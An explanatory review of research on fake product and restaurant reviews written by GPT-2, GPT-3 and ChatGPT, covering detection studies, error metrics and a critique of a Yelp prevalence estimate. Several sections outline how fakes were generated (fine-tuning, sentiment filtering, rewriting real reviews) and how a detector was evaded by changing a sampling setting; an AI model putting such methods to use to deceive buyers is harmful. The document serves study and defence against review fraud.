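# Fake product reviews and social-media posts written by GPT-3.5 and similar models: whether they convince people, and the evidence so far

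## How the studies test whether a fake text convinces

A fake review is one that aims to mislead buyers and doesn't reflect a real experience of the product or service, whether a person or software wrote it. Businesses pay for fake reviews to raise their own ratings or damage a competitor's. Since 2019, researchers have also used language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to write fake reviews and social-media posts, and have tested whether people and software can tell them from real ones. Some researchers have also tested whether readers believe the texts or act on them. People often quote the results as findings about GPT-3.5, the family of 2022 models that powered the first ChatGPT, but many come from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4.

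### Language models and how people steer them

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. To write a review, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the review is complete. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model in its GPT series, on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Web pages contain reviews, news stories and arguments, so a model that predicts them well can also produce them. Unless someone gives the model a guest's notes, the hotel stay in its review is invented. Model-written text is not always deceptive, since a guest who did stay at the hotel may use a model to tidy up an honest review.

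The two main ways to get a particular kind of text from a model are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen texts, such as Amazon reviews, which changes its internal numbers. This usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Prompting leaves the model unchanged. The user writes an instruction, sometimes with a few sample texts, and the model continues from there. The difference matters for misuse because anyone who can type a request can prompt a model, while fine-tuning takes a collection of texts, computing power and some technical skill.

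OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the full model. It listed misleading news articles and faked social-media content among the possible malicious uses, and gave fine-tuning on Amazon reviews as an example of how closely a user could control the output. The first public version was 8% of the full model's size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it released the full model, about nine months after the announcement, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

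GPT-3 came out in 2020 and was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI fine-tuned its chatbot ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, and at first offered it for free (OpenAI, 2022). GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same basic approach, next-word prediction and then fine-tuning with human feedback, but doesn't give the model's size. Most experiments with fake reviews used models far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on November 17, 2026, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

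### Fake reviews before GPT-2

Before language models could do the work, people wrote fake reviews for money. In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) named the organized form of this trade "crowdturfing", from crowdsourcing and astroturfing (a paid campaign that poses as a spontaneous one). A customer, such as a new restaurant, pays an agent, who splits the campaign into tasks of one fake positive review each. Workers post the reviews and send back links or screenshots as proof. On the larger of the two Chinese sites Wang and colleagues examined, a forum post cost about 27 cents.

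Human workers charge for each fake text and tend to post soon after a task appears, which creates a burst of reviews that platforms can spot. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues at the University of Chicago showed that software could remove both drawbacks for the buyer. They trained a recurrent neural network, an older design that here produced text one character at a time, on five-star Yelp restaurant reviews. They then recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and showed them sets of 20 reviews, up to five of which were machine-written.

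At the setting that worked best for the attacker, readers flagged only 16.2% of the machine-written reviews. An existing type of classifier, trained on reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, also did badly: at its worst, about 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written. The team's own detector, which looked for small differences in character patterns, reached an F-score between 0.80 and 0.98, depending on how many known fakes it had to learn from. (An F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right.)

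The Chicago reviews sometimes drifted off the subject, so a review of a Japanese restaurant might mention Italian dishes. In *Stay On-Topic*, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018), from Aalto University in Finland and partners in Japan, adapted translation software to turn a restaurant's name, city, cuisine and star rating into a matching review. Paid readers who knew that half the reviews were fake caught 50% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 37% of the real ones.

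Juuti and colleagues also gave 20 people with computer science training some practice and asked them to pick the four fakes in a set of 30. The participants found 20% of the new fakes and 61% of the older Chicago type, while picking at random would find about 13%. A classifier built to detect the new fakes reached an F-score of 97%, but classifiers trained on older kinds of fake missed them. The comparison between the two kinds of fake needs some caution because the Chicago team could not share its model, so Juuti's team had to rebuild it from the published description.

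### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A text can convince in several senses, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

- Does the text pass as human? Researchers mix real and model-written texts and ask readers who or what wrote each one. Brown and colleagues did this with short news articles. Readers were right 52% of the time about articles from the full GPT-3, and 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, which showed that they were paying attention.
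- Do readers believe its claims? Here the question is about content. A reader may suspect a machine and still accept that the hotel's breakfast is good. For the GPT-2 release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, as OpenAI reported, and a version half its size scored 6.72. Neither number shows how many readers would have recognized machine text.
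- Does it change what readers think or buy? This is the persuasive effect: the measured change in a reader's opinion, intention or behavior. Measuring it takes a comparison, either of the same people before and after reading or of people who saw the text with people who did not.
- Does it survive on a platform? Yelp or Amazon can check the age of the account, the posting times, the network address and whether the reviewer bought the product. A text that fools every reader may still disappear because the account behind it looks wrong.

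In the Chicago study by Yao and colleagues, readers rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real. The machine-written ones averaged 3.15 out of 5 and the genuine ones 3.28. Usefulness ratings are closer to a measure of persuasion than guesses about authorship are, but the readers did not choose a restaurant. Yao and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that one extra star on Yelp is associated with 5–9% more revenue for a restaurant. That figure is about the star rating, which can influence customers who never read the reviews.

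Neither of the early studies tested whether fake reviews would stay up on a platform. Yao and colleagues tested only the text of the reviews, and Juuti and colleagues assumed that an attacker could open as many accounts as needed.

### What the percentages mean

Suppose that a reader sees 100 real and 100 fake reviews in random order and labels each one. The figures here are invented.

| | Labeled "fake" | Labeled "real" |
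|---|---|---|
| 100 fake reviews | 40 | 60 |
| 100 real reviews | 10 | 90 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, which here is 130 out of 200, or 65%. The chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 50% here. It would be 25% if the reader had to find one fake among four reviews.

Recall for fakes is the share of fakes that the reader catches, in this case 40%. The false negative rate is the share that slips through, 60%. The false positive rate is the share of real reviews that the reader wrongly calls fake, 10%. Precision is the share of "fake" labels that are right, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

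F = 2 × (0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53

Accuracy alone can be misleading. If half of 200 reviews are fake, a reader who labels every review "real" gets 50% right, the same as expected from tossing a coin, but catches no fakes.

Detectors, the programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, usually give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a review counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but wrongly flags more real reviews. If a detector misses 25 of 100 fakes and flags 25 of 100 real reviews at the same threshold, its two error rates are equal, and its equal error rate is 25%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%. The measure is useful for comparing detectors, but a platform that wants to avoid flagging honest customers' reviews would set a higher threshold.

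Precision and accuracy also depend on the mix of real and fake reviews, so figures from a test with half fakes are not comparable to figures from a test with one fake in eight. Given 1,000 reviews of which 120 are fake, close to the proportion in the Chicago study, the same reader with the same habits would catch 48 fakes and wrongly flag 88 real reviews. Precision would fall from 80% to about 35%. Labeling every review "real" would be 88% accurate in that mix.

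The form of the question can also shift the result. Brown and colleagues let readers answer "I don't know" and excluded those answers from the accuracy figure. In *Combat AI With AI*, a study of restaurant reviews written by GPT-3, Gambetti and Han (2023) showed readers pairs of one human and one machine review and offered an "unsure" option to reduce random guessing. Readers who know that each pair contains one fake have no reason to trust both reviews, so a test with pairs can miss a tendency to trust every review.

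### Fakes that people wrote

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues tested whether people could spot fake reviews written by humans. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per review to write 400 glowing reviews of Chicago hotels, as if for the hotel's marketing department, and mixed these with 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. Three student volunteers judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake, and were 53.1%, 56.9% and 61.9% accurate. Only the best of the three did clearly better than chance.

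The student who was 56.9% accurate caught 15 of the 80 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of the 80 real reviews. Psychologists call this tendency to believe "truth bias", and all three students had it. A classifier that relied mainly on single words and word pairs reached 89.8% accuracy on the full set.

Three students are a very small sample, but larger studies have found similar results. In *Illusions of truth* (Plotkina, Munzel and Pallud, 2020), 407 consumers were still only 57% accurate after being told the signs of a fake review, compared with 81% for an automated tool. Suspicion does not seem to help much either. In research by Kronrod (2019), participants who became more suspicious called more reviews fictitious, but their detection rate did not improve overall. The earlier results that Gambetti and Han collected range from 52% accuracy on average to 65% for the best single judge.

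Readers who score 52% on reviews by a language model are doing only slightly worse than people did with human-written fakes, and perhaps no worse. A score near chance therefore doesn't show that AI has made fakes harder to spot. To show that, a study would have to test the same readers on both kinds of fake.

The quality of machine text has improved. In the news-article test by Brown and colleagues, readers identified whether articles were machine-written with 76% accuracy for the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% for the largest, where guessing would give about 50%. The test did not cover reviews, but it shows clearly enough that readers became worse at recognizing machine text as the models grew.

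## Product reviews written by GPT-2

GPT-2 could already write fluent English when it came out in 2019, so anyone who wanted fake reviews only had to adapt it, whereas the teams in Chicago and Finland had to build their own review generators. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) adapted the smallest version, which has 117 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to produce a large set of fake Amazon reviews and trained software to recognize them.

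The two GPT-2 studies are now dated. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, and *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor software could tell newer models' reviews from real ones. The GPT-2 studies still matter because they seem to contradict each other about whether software can detect fake reviews.

### From one real review to many fakes

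Adelani and colleagues' attack starts with a real review that has the sentiment the attacker wants, positive or negative. GPT-2 continues from this review, so the new text tends to pick up some of its subject and tone. A classifier based on Google's language model BERT then labels each new text as positive or negative, and the attacker discards those with the wrong sentiment. The method doesn't require any editing of the wording, whereas the Chicago team's software swapped nouns to make a review fit its restaurant.

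Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 sometimes produced text that did not look like a review. The team therefore used one machine with a graphics processor to fine-tune it on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, which took two weeks, and separately on 560,000 Yelp reviews, which took five days. The classifier needed only a few hours of training and identified the sentiment of real reviews with about 96% accuracy.

Adelani and colleagues compared four generators: GPT-2 with fine-tuning, GPT-2 without it, and two that used an mLSTM, a recurrent network more elaborate than the Chicago team's. In one of the mLSTM generators, the researchers fixed an internal value that tracks sentiment. For each site, every generator wrote 20 fake reviews from each of 1,000 real ones.

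Fine-tuned GPT-2 kept the sentiment of the original review in 67.0% of its Amazon fakes and 67.7% of its Yelp fakes. Unrelated text would match about half the time if positive and negative reviews were equally common, so the original review steers the sentiment only weakly. The attack therefore depends on the filter, which adds little burden for the attacker because it discards only about a third of the output.

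However, the filter does not check what a review is about. Given a real review complaining about a shirt with a hole in it, fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote a complaint about a rude store manager, and the mLSTM wrote one about overpriced restaurant food. Both have the right sentiment, but the restaurant complaint would look odd on a clothing store's page.

### What the 80 volunteers could tell

The team recruited 80 volunteers, 39 of them native English speakers. The test used 50 short real reviews from each site and, for each generator, the fakes whose sentiment was closest to the originals. The volunteers first rated the fluency of reviews from 1 to 5. They then saw sets of four reviews, one real and three fake, and picked the one most likely to be real, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

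| Who or what wrote the review | Fluency, Amazon | Fluency, Yelp | Real one picked, Amazon | Real one picked, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2.95 | 3.49 | – | – |
| GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 3.06 | 2.70 | 29.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 3.23 | 3.30 | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| mLSTM | 3.21 | 3.04 | 25.4% | 34.6% |
| mLSTM, fixed sentiment | 3.47 | 2.88 | 29.1% | 26.7% |

On Amazon, reviews from all four generators scored higher for fluency than customers' reviews. On Yelp, all four scored lower, though fine-tuned GPT-2 came close. The Amazon result is partly due to the customers' reviews, which scored slightly below the middle of the scale. Many honest shoppers write carelessly, so fluent writing is not a sign of a real purchase. The volunteers also did not rate credibility, which is different from fluency.

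Participants' picks were correct 20.8% to 34.6% of the time, which Adelani and colleagues called roughly equivalent to random selection. The highest figure was for the mLSTM on Yelp, and the figures for fine-tuned GPT-2 were 25.9% and 28.3%. Native speakers had no consistent advantage; they did better with fine-tuned GPT-2 on both sites but worse with the mLSTM.

The volunteers made 1,025 picks. If each of the eight percentages is based on an equal share, about 128 picks, then guessing would give results between roughly 17% and 33% in 19 cases out of 20. Only the 34.6% result is outside that range. The eight percentages average 27.5%, barely above chance. But 128 picks are too few to distinguish people who are guessing from people who are slightly better at spotting the real review, such as those who find it 30% of the time.

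The test also favored the generators in some ways. The team cut every review to its first three sentences, which left a model little room to wander off the subject or contradict itself. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, a survey by Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), cites earlier research that found people are good at noticing these faults. Most of the volunteers judged only ten sets, so they had little chance to learn what the fakes looked like, and they had no money at stake.

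In another way, the test was harder for the generators than a shopping site would be, because the volunteers knew that three of every four reviews were fake. Shoppers usually have no such warning. Nobody in the study chose a product or reported wanting one, so the results concern only whether the text passes as human.

### General-purpose detectors

Adelani and colleagues also tried existing detectors, including Grover and GLTR, on reviews from fine-tuned GPT-2. Grover is a language model that writes fake news articles, and its developers also trained a version to recognize them. GLTR uses a language model to rank all possible words at each position in a text by probability, then shows the rank of the word that was actually used. Human writers choose improbable words more often. In the real Amazon reviews, 4.3% of the words ranked below the top 1,000, compared with 1.7% in the fakes.

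The two versions of the study give quite different impressions of these tools. In the 2019 version, Grover caught 97% of the Amazon fakes and 87% of the Yelp fakes. OpenAI repeated the 97% figure as a "detection accuracy" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the staged release of GPT-2. But Grover's test set had 150 fake reviews and no real ones, so the figure is recall, the share of fakes caught, and a program that called every review fake would have scored 100%.

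The 2019 version of the paper suggested using GLTR to count a review as real if more than 4% of its words ranked below the language model's top 1,000 predictions. This rule was 92% accurate on Amazon reviews and 84% accurate on Yelp reviews, but the team proposed the cutoff after measuring these shares in real and fake reviews, so it would need testing on new ones.

The 2020 conference version used a fairer measure, the equal error rate, on 80 real and 160 fake reviews, and added OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. GLTR had an equal error rate of 38.5% over both sites, and OpenAI's detector had 23.5%. Combining the two gave the best result, 22.5%. At that rate, the combined detector misses more than one in five fake reviews and wrongly flags more than one in five real ones.

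*DeepTrust* (2022), a paper on financial text that reprints these figures, argues that 240 reviews are too few to show which detector is best. This is true of the leading results, because each of the 80 real reviews accounts for 1.25 percentage points of the false positive rate, more than the gap between 22.5% and 23.5%. The gap between GLTR and the other detectors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

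OpenAI got a similar result when it fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept a detection method based on the original model. The method's accuracy dropped to 76%, close to the 77.5% that corresponds to an equal error rate of 22.5%.

### A classifier trained on the same generator

Salminen and colleagues compared GPT-2 with ULMFiT, a 2018 language model that uses a recurrent network. They fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, judged GPT-2's output better and used GPT-2 to build a dataset for training and testing detectors. According to *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (2025), the dataset contains 20,216 real reviews and the same number of GPT-2 reviews.

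The best classifier, fakeRoBERTa, distinguished the two kinds of review in this dataset with 96% accuracy, according to *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* (Tukmacheva, Oseledets and Frolov, 2023). It is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text rather than generating it. Human judges did not do significantly better than random guessing. They also agreed with one another less than the algorithms did, which suggests that they had no shared idea of how to recognise machine-written reviews.

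### Why the results differ

In both studies, people did little or no better than guessing. The studies disagree about how well software detects the fake reviews, largely because the detectors were trained on different text. Grover was trained on news articles, many of which it had generated itself. OpenAI's detector was trained on web pages and on imitations of them by the original GPT-2. Neither was trained on product reviews by a fine-tuned GPT-2. FakeRoBERTa was trained on thousands of such reviews, then tested on other reviews from the same model.

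A classifier learns whatever differences separate human from machine text in its training data. Some of these differences may be common to all machine text, but others come from one model, one set of training reviews or even one setting. If the test reviews come from the same source as the training data, both kinds of difference work equally well, so the score does not show which kind the classifier relies on.

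OpenAI's report contains a clear demonstration. When a language model picks its next word, the user can let it draw from all possible words or only from a list of the most likely ones, for example the top 40. The shorter list prevents bizarre word choices, but it also removes the rare words that people sometimes use. OpenAI trained a RoBERTa detector on text that the full GPT-2 had written with the top-40 setting, and then tested it on new text from the same model:

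| Setting used to write the test texts | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 40 words | 99.1% |
| Variable shortlist of likely words | 73.3% |
| All words | 50.2% |

Half of the test texts were human-written, so 50.2% is no better than guessing. The detector had apparently learned to rely on the absence of rare words. An attacker would have evaded it by changing one setting, without altering the model.

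The choice of training texts can reduce this weakness. When OpenAI trained its detector on texts written with the variable shortlist, accuracy stayed at about 94% or higher for the full GPT-2 under all three settings. Training on a mix of texts from different settings also helped the detector recognise output from fine-tuned models, such as Amazon reviews. According to Tukmacheva and colleagues, Salminen and colleagues used different kinds of model for writing and for detecting, so that the classifier would not simply share the generator's tendencies. This does not solve the problem, because the training examples still come from a single generator.

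A platform would also need many examples to train a detector. Jawahar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on Amazon reviews written by the largest GPT-2 and measured how many examples it needed to reach 90% accuracy. It needed 15,000 examples each of real and fake reviews when the fake ones were written from a fixed list of likely words, 50,000 when they were written from the variable shortlist, and 200,000 when they were drawn from all words. A platform would struggle to collect that many without knowing which reviews are fake or which model wrote them.

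They also read 100 of the fakes that had got past the detector. They judged 73 to be fluent enough to confuse people, and 27 of these were very short, with a median of 24 words, such as "Love it. best sweeper". In OpenAI's tests, detection accuracy passed 90% only when texts reached around 70 words, and many product reviews are shorter than that. Ten of the fakes contained factual errors, such as crediting an actor who was not in the film. A detector that looks only at word patterns cannot check a cast list.

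Tukmacheva and colleagues retrained fakeRoBERTa on 14,000 real Google reviews and 14,000 fakes by GPT-J, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. The classifier reached only 50% accuracy, and they inferred that the fakes were very similar to the real reviews. But it also scored just 49% on the reviews it had trained on, so it had probably failed to learn anything, and the result is weak evidence about GPT-J's fakes.

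More recent work suggests that changing the subject of a text can lower a detector's score more than changing the model that wrote it. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on answers by ChatGPT and tested them on five models they had not seen. On the same collection of questions, a RoBERTa detector scored between 0.976 and 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a different collection, another detector scored only 0.499 to 0.607, whichever model had written the answers.

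Detectors can still do poorly on text from a model they weren't trained on. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) found this when detectors trained on text from the models Qwen or Solar were tested on text from Llama. It also found that a detector trained on scientific abstracts was as little as 57% accurate on news, while detectors trained on reviews did better.

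### Limits of the Salminen dataset

The classifier was 96% accurate on an even mix of real and fake reviews, but it would be less useful on a shopping site if fakes were rarer there. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of new reviews and the classifier was right 96% of the time about both kinds, about four in five of the reviews it flagged would be real.

Later scores on the dataset also need to be read with care. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier* reported an accuracy above 95%, but it first removed reviews whose closest neighbors belonged to the other class, which shrank the dataset from 40,432 reviews to 21,905. The test reviews came from this smaller set, so they excluded many of the hardest cases.

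The labels are also a problem, because "real" only means that the review came from Amazon, where some reviews are fakes that people were paid to write. A classifier trained on these labels learns to detect GPT-2's writing rather than dishonesty. It could flag an honest review that a satisfied customer polished with a model, and miss a fake one written by a paid human.

Salminen and colleagues also tested their classifier on human-written fakes and reported that it was effective. Three years later, Salminen, Mustak and colleagues (2025) were more cautious, calling human-written fakes "an open challenge" in *Decoding deception in the online marketplace*. They asked 307 people in the United Kingdom to each write five reviews of invented brands and five of products or services they had used. The best classifier, based on BERT, was 82.6% accurate, while older methods that rely on word frequencies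 reached 63% to 65%.

Even these figures may overstate how well the software detects fake reviews. The participants described 41% of their invented reviews as negative, but only 13% of their real ones. A rule that called every negative review fake and every other review real would have been right 64% of the time, about as often as the older methods. That rule would miss every five-star review that a business buys for itself.

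## Restaurant and hotel reviews written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The GPT-2 fakes in Adelani and colleagues' study drifted from shirts to restaurants because GPT-2 had only an opening text to keep it on topic. With GPT-3, a user could supply the facts and ask for a review based on them. Gambetti and Han generated 12,000 reviews this way, without fine-tuning the model, and tested whether people and software could recognize them as machine-written. They also tried to estimate how many model-written reviews were already on Yelp, but that estimate is much weaker than the rest of their study.

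### Rewriting real Yelp reviews

Gambetti and Han collected 447,295 Yelp reviews of 5,959 restaurants in New York City. About a fifth came from "elite" users, whom Yelp vets and expects to post thoughtful reviews regularly. The researchers treated the elite users' reviews as genuine and drew 12,000 of them at random. For each one, they gave GPT-3 the restaurant's name and the customer's text and asked it to write a review based on both. They used Davinci, the most expensive of the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then sold, and Curie, a cheaper one.

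Davinci cost two cents per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The real reviews averaged about 140 words, so a review and its rewrite came to roughly 400 tokens and cost less than a cent. A forum post by a human worker cost about 27 cents in Wang and colleagues' 2011 study, though that price included posting it.

One customer's review described a brunch of shrimp and grits with okra and molasses corn bread, and complained about the long wait. GPT-3's version of the review keeps the dishes and the complaint, but leaves out the owner, who had come out to greet the tables. It also gets the verdict wrong. The customer gave four stars despite the wait, while the reviewer in GPT-3's version would have given four stars if the restaurant had dealt with the problem.

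The dishes and complaints that make such a review believable therefore came from real customers. The owner of a new restaurant with no reviews would have to supply these details or let the model invent them, and the study did not test whether readers would notice invented details. The method more closely resembles a different kind of fraud, in which someone rewords a genuine review and posts it from another account.

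### What 80 readers could tell

Gambetti and Han recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded 10 attempts with inattentive answers. Participants saw 15 practice pairs, each with one human and one GPT-3 review, and then tried to pick the GPT-3 review in 38 more pairs. They were right 57.13% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and answered "unsure" in 11.15% of cases.

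Gambetti and Han concluded that people generally can't tell the two kinds of review apart, but their results suggest that people can, slightly. Participants averaged 57.13% correct, with a standard deviation of 13.57 percentage points. If that is the spread among the 80 participants, the average is uncertain by only about three points in either direction, so pure guessing is a very unlikely explanation. The 57.13% may count "unsure" as a wrong answer, in which case participants who made a choice were right about 64% of the time.

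The results depended on which reviews the researchers paired:

| | Reviews of 100–140 words | Reviews of 140–180 words |
|---|---|---|
| Same restaurant | 61.93% | 61.39% |
| Different restaurants | 55.11% | 50.76% |

Participants did significantly worse with long reviews of different restaurants than with either kind of same-restaurant pair. The other differences could be due to chance. Perhaps reviews of the same place are easier to compare because differences in food and service don't distract from the writing, but the study did not test this. Yelp groups reviews by restaurant, so the scores of about 61% to 62% on same-restaurant pairs are closer to how well a diner could do. But participants knew what share of the reviews was fake, and nobody measured whether the reviews influenced them, as in Adelani and colleagues' test.

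### Software trained on the same rewrites

Gambetti and Han trained and tuned detectors on 80% of their 24,000 real and rewritten reviews and tested them on the other 4,800. Their best detector was a fine-tuned version of GPT-Neo, an open model that copies GPT-3's design. It had 125 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2.

| Detector | Accuracy | Share of fakes caught (recall) | Share of flags that were right (precision) |
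|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public detector | 76.78% | 64.98% | 84.87% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 85.07% | 82.34% | 87.00% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 94.63% | 94.65% | 94.57% |
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuned, chosen threshold | 95.51% | 95.15% | 95.80% |

OpenAI's detector, built for GPT-2, missed about a third of the GPT-3 reviews. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that used only how often each word appeared, did better because it had been trained on GPT-3 reviews. GPT-Neo's 95.51% and fakeRoBERTa's 96% were both measured on reviews from the same source as their training reviews.

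### How many Yelp reviews did a model write?

Gambetti and Han then ran the GPT-Neo detector on 131,266 reviews that non-elite users had posted since 2021 and that had passed Yelp's own filter. The detector gives each review a probability of being machine-written and flags those above a chosen threshold. At 0.57, the threshold that had worked best on the validation data, it flagged 8.48% of the reviews, about 11,100. At 0.99, the strictest setting, it flagged 0.10%, about 130. Gambetti and Han wrote that "up to 8.48%" of the reviews were AI-generated fakes.

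However, the share of reviews that a detector flags is not the share that a model wrote, because the detector misses some machine-written reviews and wrongly flags some human ones. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written reviews, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The flagged share *m* is then:

m = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the true share gives:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

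Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

Gambetti and Han reported recall and precision, and the false positive rate follows from these. Suppose that the test contains 100 fake and 100 real reviews. With a recall of 95.15%, the detector correctly flags 95.15 fakes. These make up 95.80% of all flags, so there are 99.32 flags in total, of which 4.17 fall on real reviews. The false positive rate is therefore about 4.17%, and the corrected estimate is:

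p = (0.0848 − 0.0417) / (0.9515 − 0.0417) ≈ 0.047

This reduces the estimated share from 8.48% to about 4.7%, or roughly 6,200 reviews. It also means nearly half of the flags, about 5,200 of 11,100, would be mistakes.

Even 4.7% is only right if the detector makes the same errors on ordinary users' reviews as on elite users' reviews, which were the only human reviews in the test. The estimate changes quickly with the false positive rate:

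| Share of ordinary users' own reviews wrongly flagged | Estimated share written by a model |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0% |
| 4.17%, as for elite users | 4.7% |
| 6% | 2.8% |
| 8.48% | 0% |

If the detector wrongly flags about one in twelve of the reviews that ordinary users write themselves, false alarms alone explain the whole result.

### Fraud or false alarms?

False alarms were probably more common among ordinary users, because the reviews in the scan were much shorter than the elite reviews the detector was trained on, which averaged 140 words. Gambetti and Han estimated reading time at 14.69 milliseconds per character, which gave an average of 5.21 seconds for the unflagged reviews and 2.87 seconds for the flagged ones. Those times correspond to about 355 and 195 characters, or very roughly 65 and 35 words. A 35-word review contains far less evidence of who wrote it than a 140-word review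 does.

A detector's error rate can also vary greatly between groups of writers, so a rate measured on one group may be badly wrong for another. In a 2023 Stanford study, seven popular detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, according to the University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (2026). That figure does not apply to the GPT-Neo detector, because the study tested general-purpose tools, which have since changed, and used essays rather than reviews.

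The flagged reviews were also more positive than the others, averaging 4.37 stars against 3.94, and contained about four fewer difficult words each. The accounts behind them had posted fewer reviews, 33 on average against 44, and about half as many photos. Gambetti and Han noted that earlier researchers had found similar patterns in human-written fakes. These patterns fit a fraudster with a new account, but they also fit a genuine customer who posts occasionally, liked the food and wrote a short, simple review.

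Fraud explains some of the results less well. Earlier research found that restaurants with few reviews have more to gain from fakes, and that chains are less likely to post them. In the scan, the flagged reviews were of restaurants with slightly more reviews than average, and chains were no different from other restaurants.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is also awkward for the fraud explanation. For a text of *t* tokens, it is:

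perplexity = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ]

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 80, the perplexity would be 80. Machine text usually scores lower than human text because language models tend to produce likely words. But at the chosen threshold, the flagged reviews scored higher than the rest (83.38 against 78.70). They scored lower only when Gambetti and Han raised the threshold above 0.7. The researchers suggested that stricter thresholds include fewer misclassified reviews, which implies that the set behind the 8.48% figure contained many.

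Gambetti and Han could have used the reviews they excluded to measure the detector's false positive rate on ordinary users. They left out reviews from 2020 and earlier because GPT-3 only became available in 2020. By subtraction, the excluded reviews include about 224,000 by ordinary users. Nearly all of these were written before anyone could have used GPT-3, so almost every flag would have been a mistake.

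Gambetti and Han also used location data from mobile phones to compare visits, and found that restaurants with flagged reviews had an average of 2,866, compared with 3,004 for the others. The difference was less than 5%, and they made no claim about cause and effect. Santos and Antonio (2025), in *Improving trust in online reviews*, objected that the data came from the COVID-19 pandemic and that a longer period would be needed. Gambetti and Han had acknowledged that lockdowns might have affected the number of visits.

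These cautions have tended to be left out. The abstract of the conference version, *Dissecting AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (Gambetti and Han, 2023), describes machine-generated reviews as "more prevalent in low-traffic restaurants", although the researchers only knew which reviews their detector had flagged. Santos and Antonio likewise list higher ratings and less active accounts among the characteristics of AI-generated reviews. Some of the flagged reviews may well have been machine-written, but the scan can't show how many. Even a machine-written review isn't necessarily fake, because a customer may have used GPT-3 to describe a real meal.

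### ChatGPT's restaurant reviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within about two months, Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub tested whether software could recognize its restaurant reviews in *ChatGPT or Human?* (2023). They call the model only "ChatGPT", but it must have been a GPT-3.5 model because GPT-4 did not come out until March 2023.

The team started with a public collection of 1,000 short human reviews and removed those with fewer than 11 words. They asked ChatGPT to write 395 new reviews, varying the tone, length and aspects of a restaurant to cover, and separately to rephrase each human review. For each of these two sets, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT, to distinguish ChatGPT's texts from the human ones. For comparison, they also used a simple rule to classify a review as machine-written if its perplexity was below a cutoff.

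| | New reviews | Rephrased reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of DistilBERT | 98% | 79% |
| Accuracy of the perplexity rule | 84% | 69% |
| Average perplexity of ChatGPT's texts (human reviews: 84) | 34 | 47 |

A rephrased review keeps the customer's subject and often much of the wording. In one example, ChatGPT changed "a huge belly" to "a big appetite" and left most of the sentence unchanged. Some of its answers were exact copies of the original, and the team removed those.

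DistilBERT's 79% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "ChatGPT" would have been about 60% accurate. The published precision and recall imply that about 60% of the test texts were ChatGPT's. DistilBERT missed 23% of the rephrased reviews and wrongly flagged 20% of the human ones. A human review could also appear in the training data while its rephrased version appeared in the test, which may have affected the score.

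GPT-Neo did much better on GPT-3's rewrites than DistilBERT did on ChatGPT's, but its texts were about 140 words long and it had around 15,000 training examples. Mitrović and colleagues had at most about 2,000 texts, mostly of one or two sentences. Their 20% false positive rate does not apply directly to another detector, but it makes a rate of 8.5% on the short reviews in the Yelp scan quite plausible.

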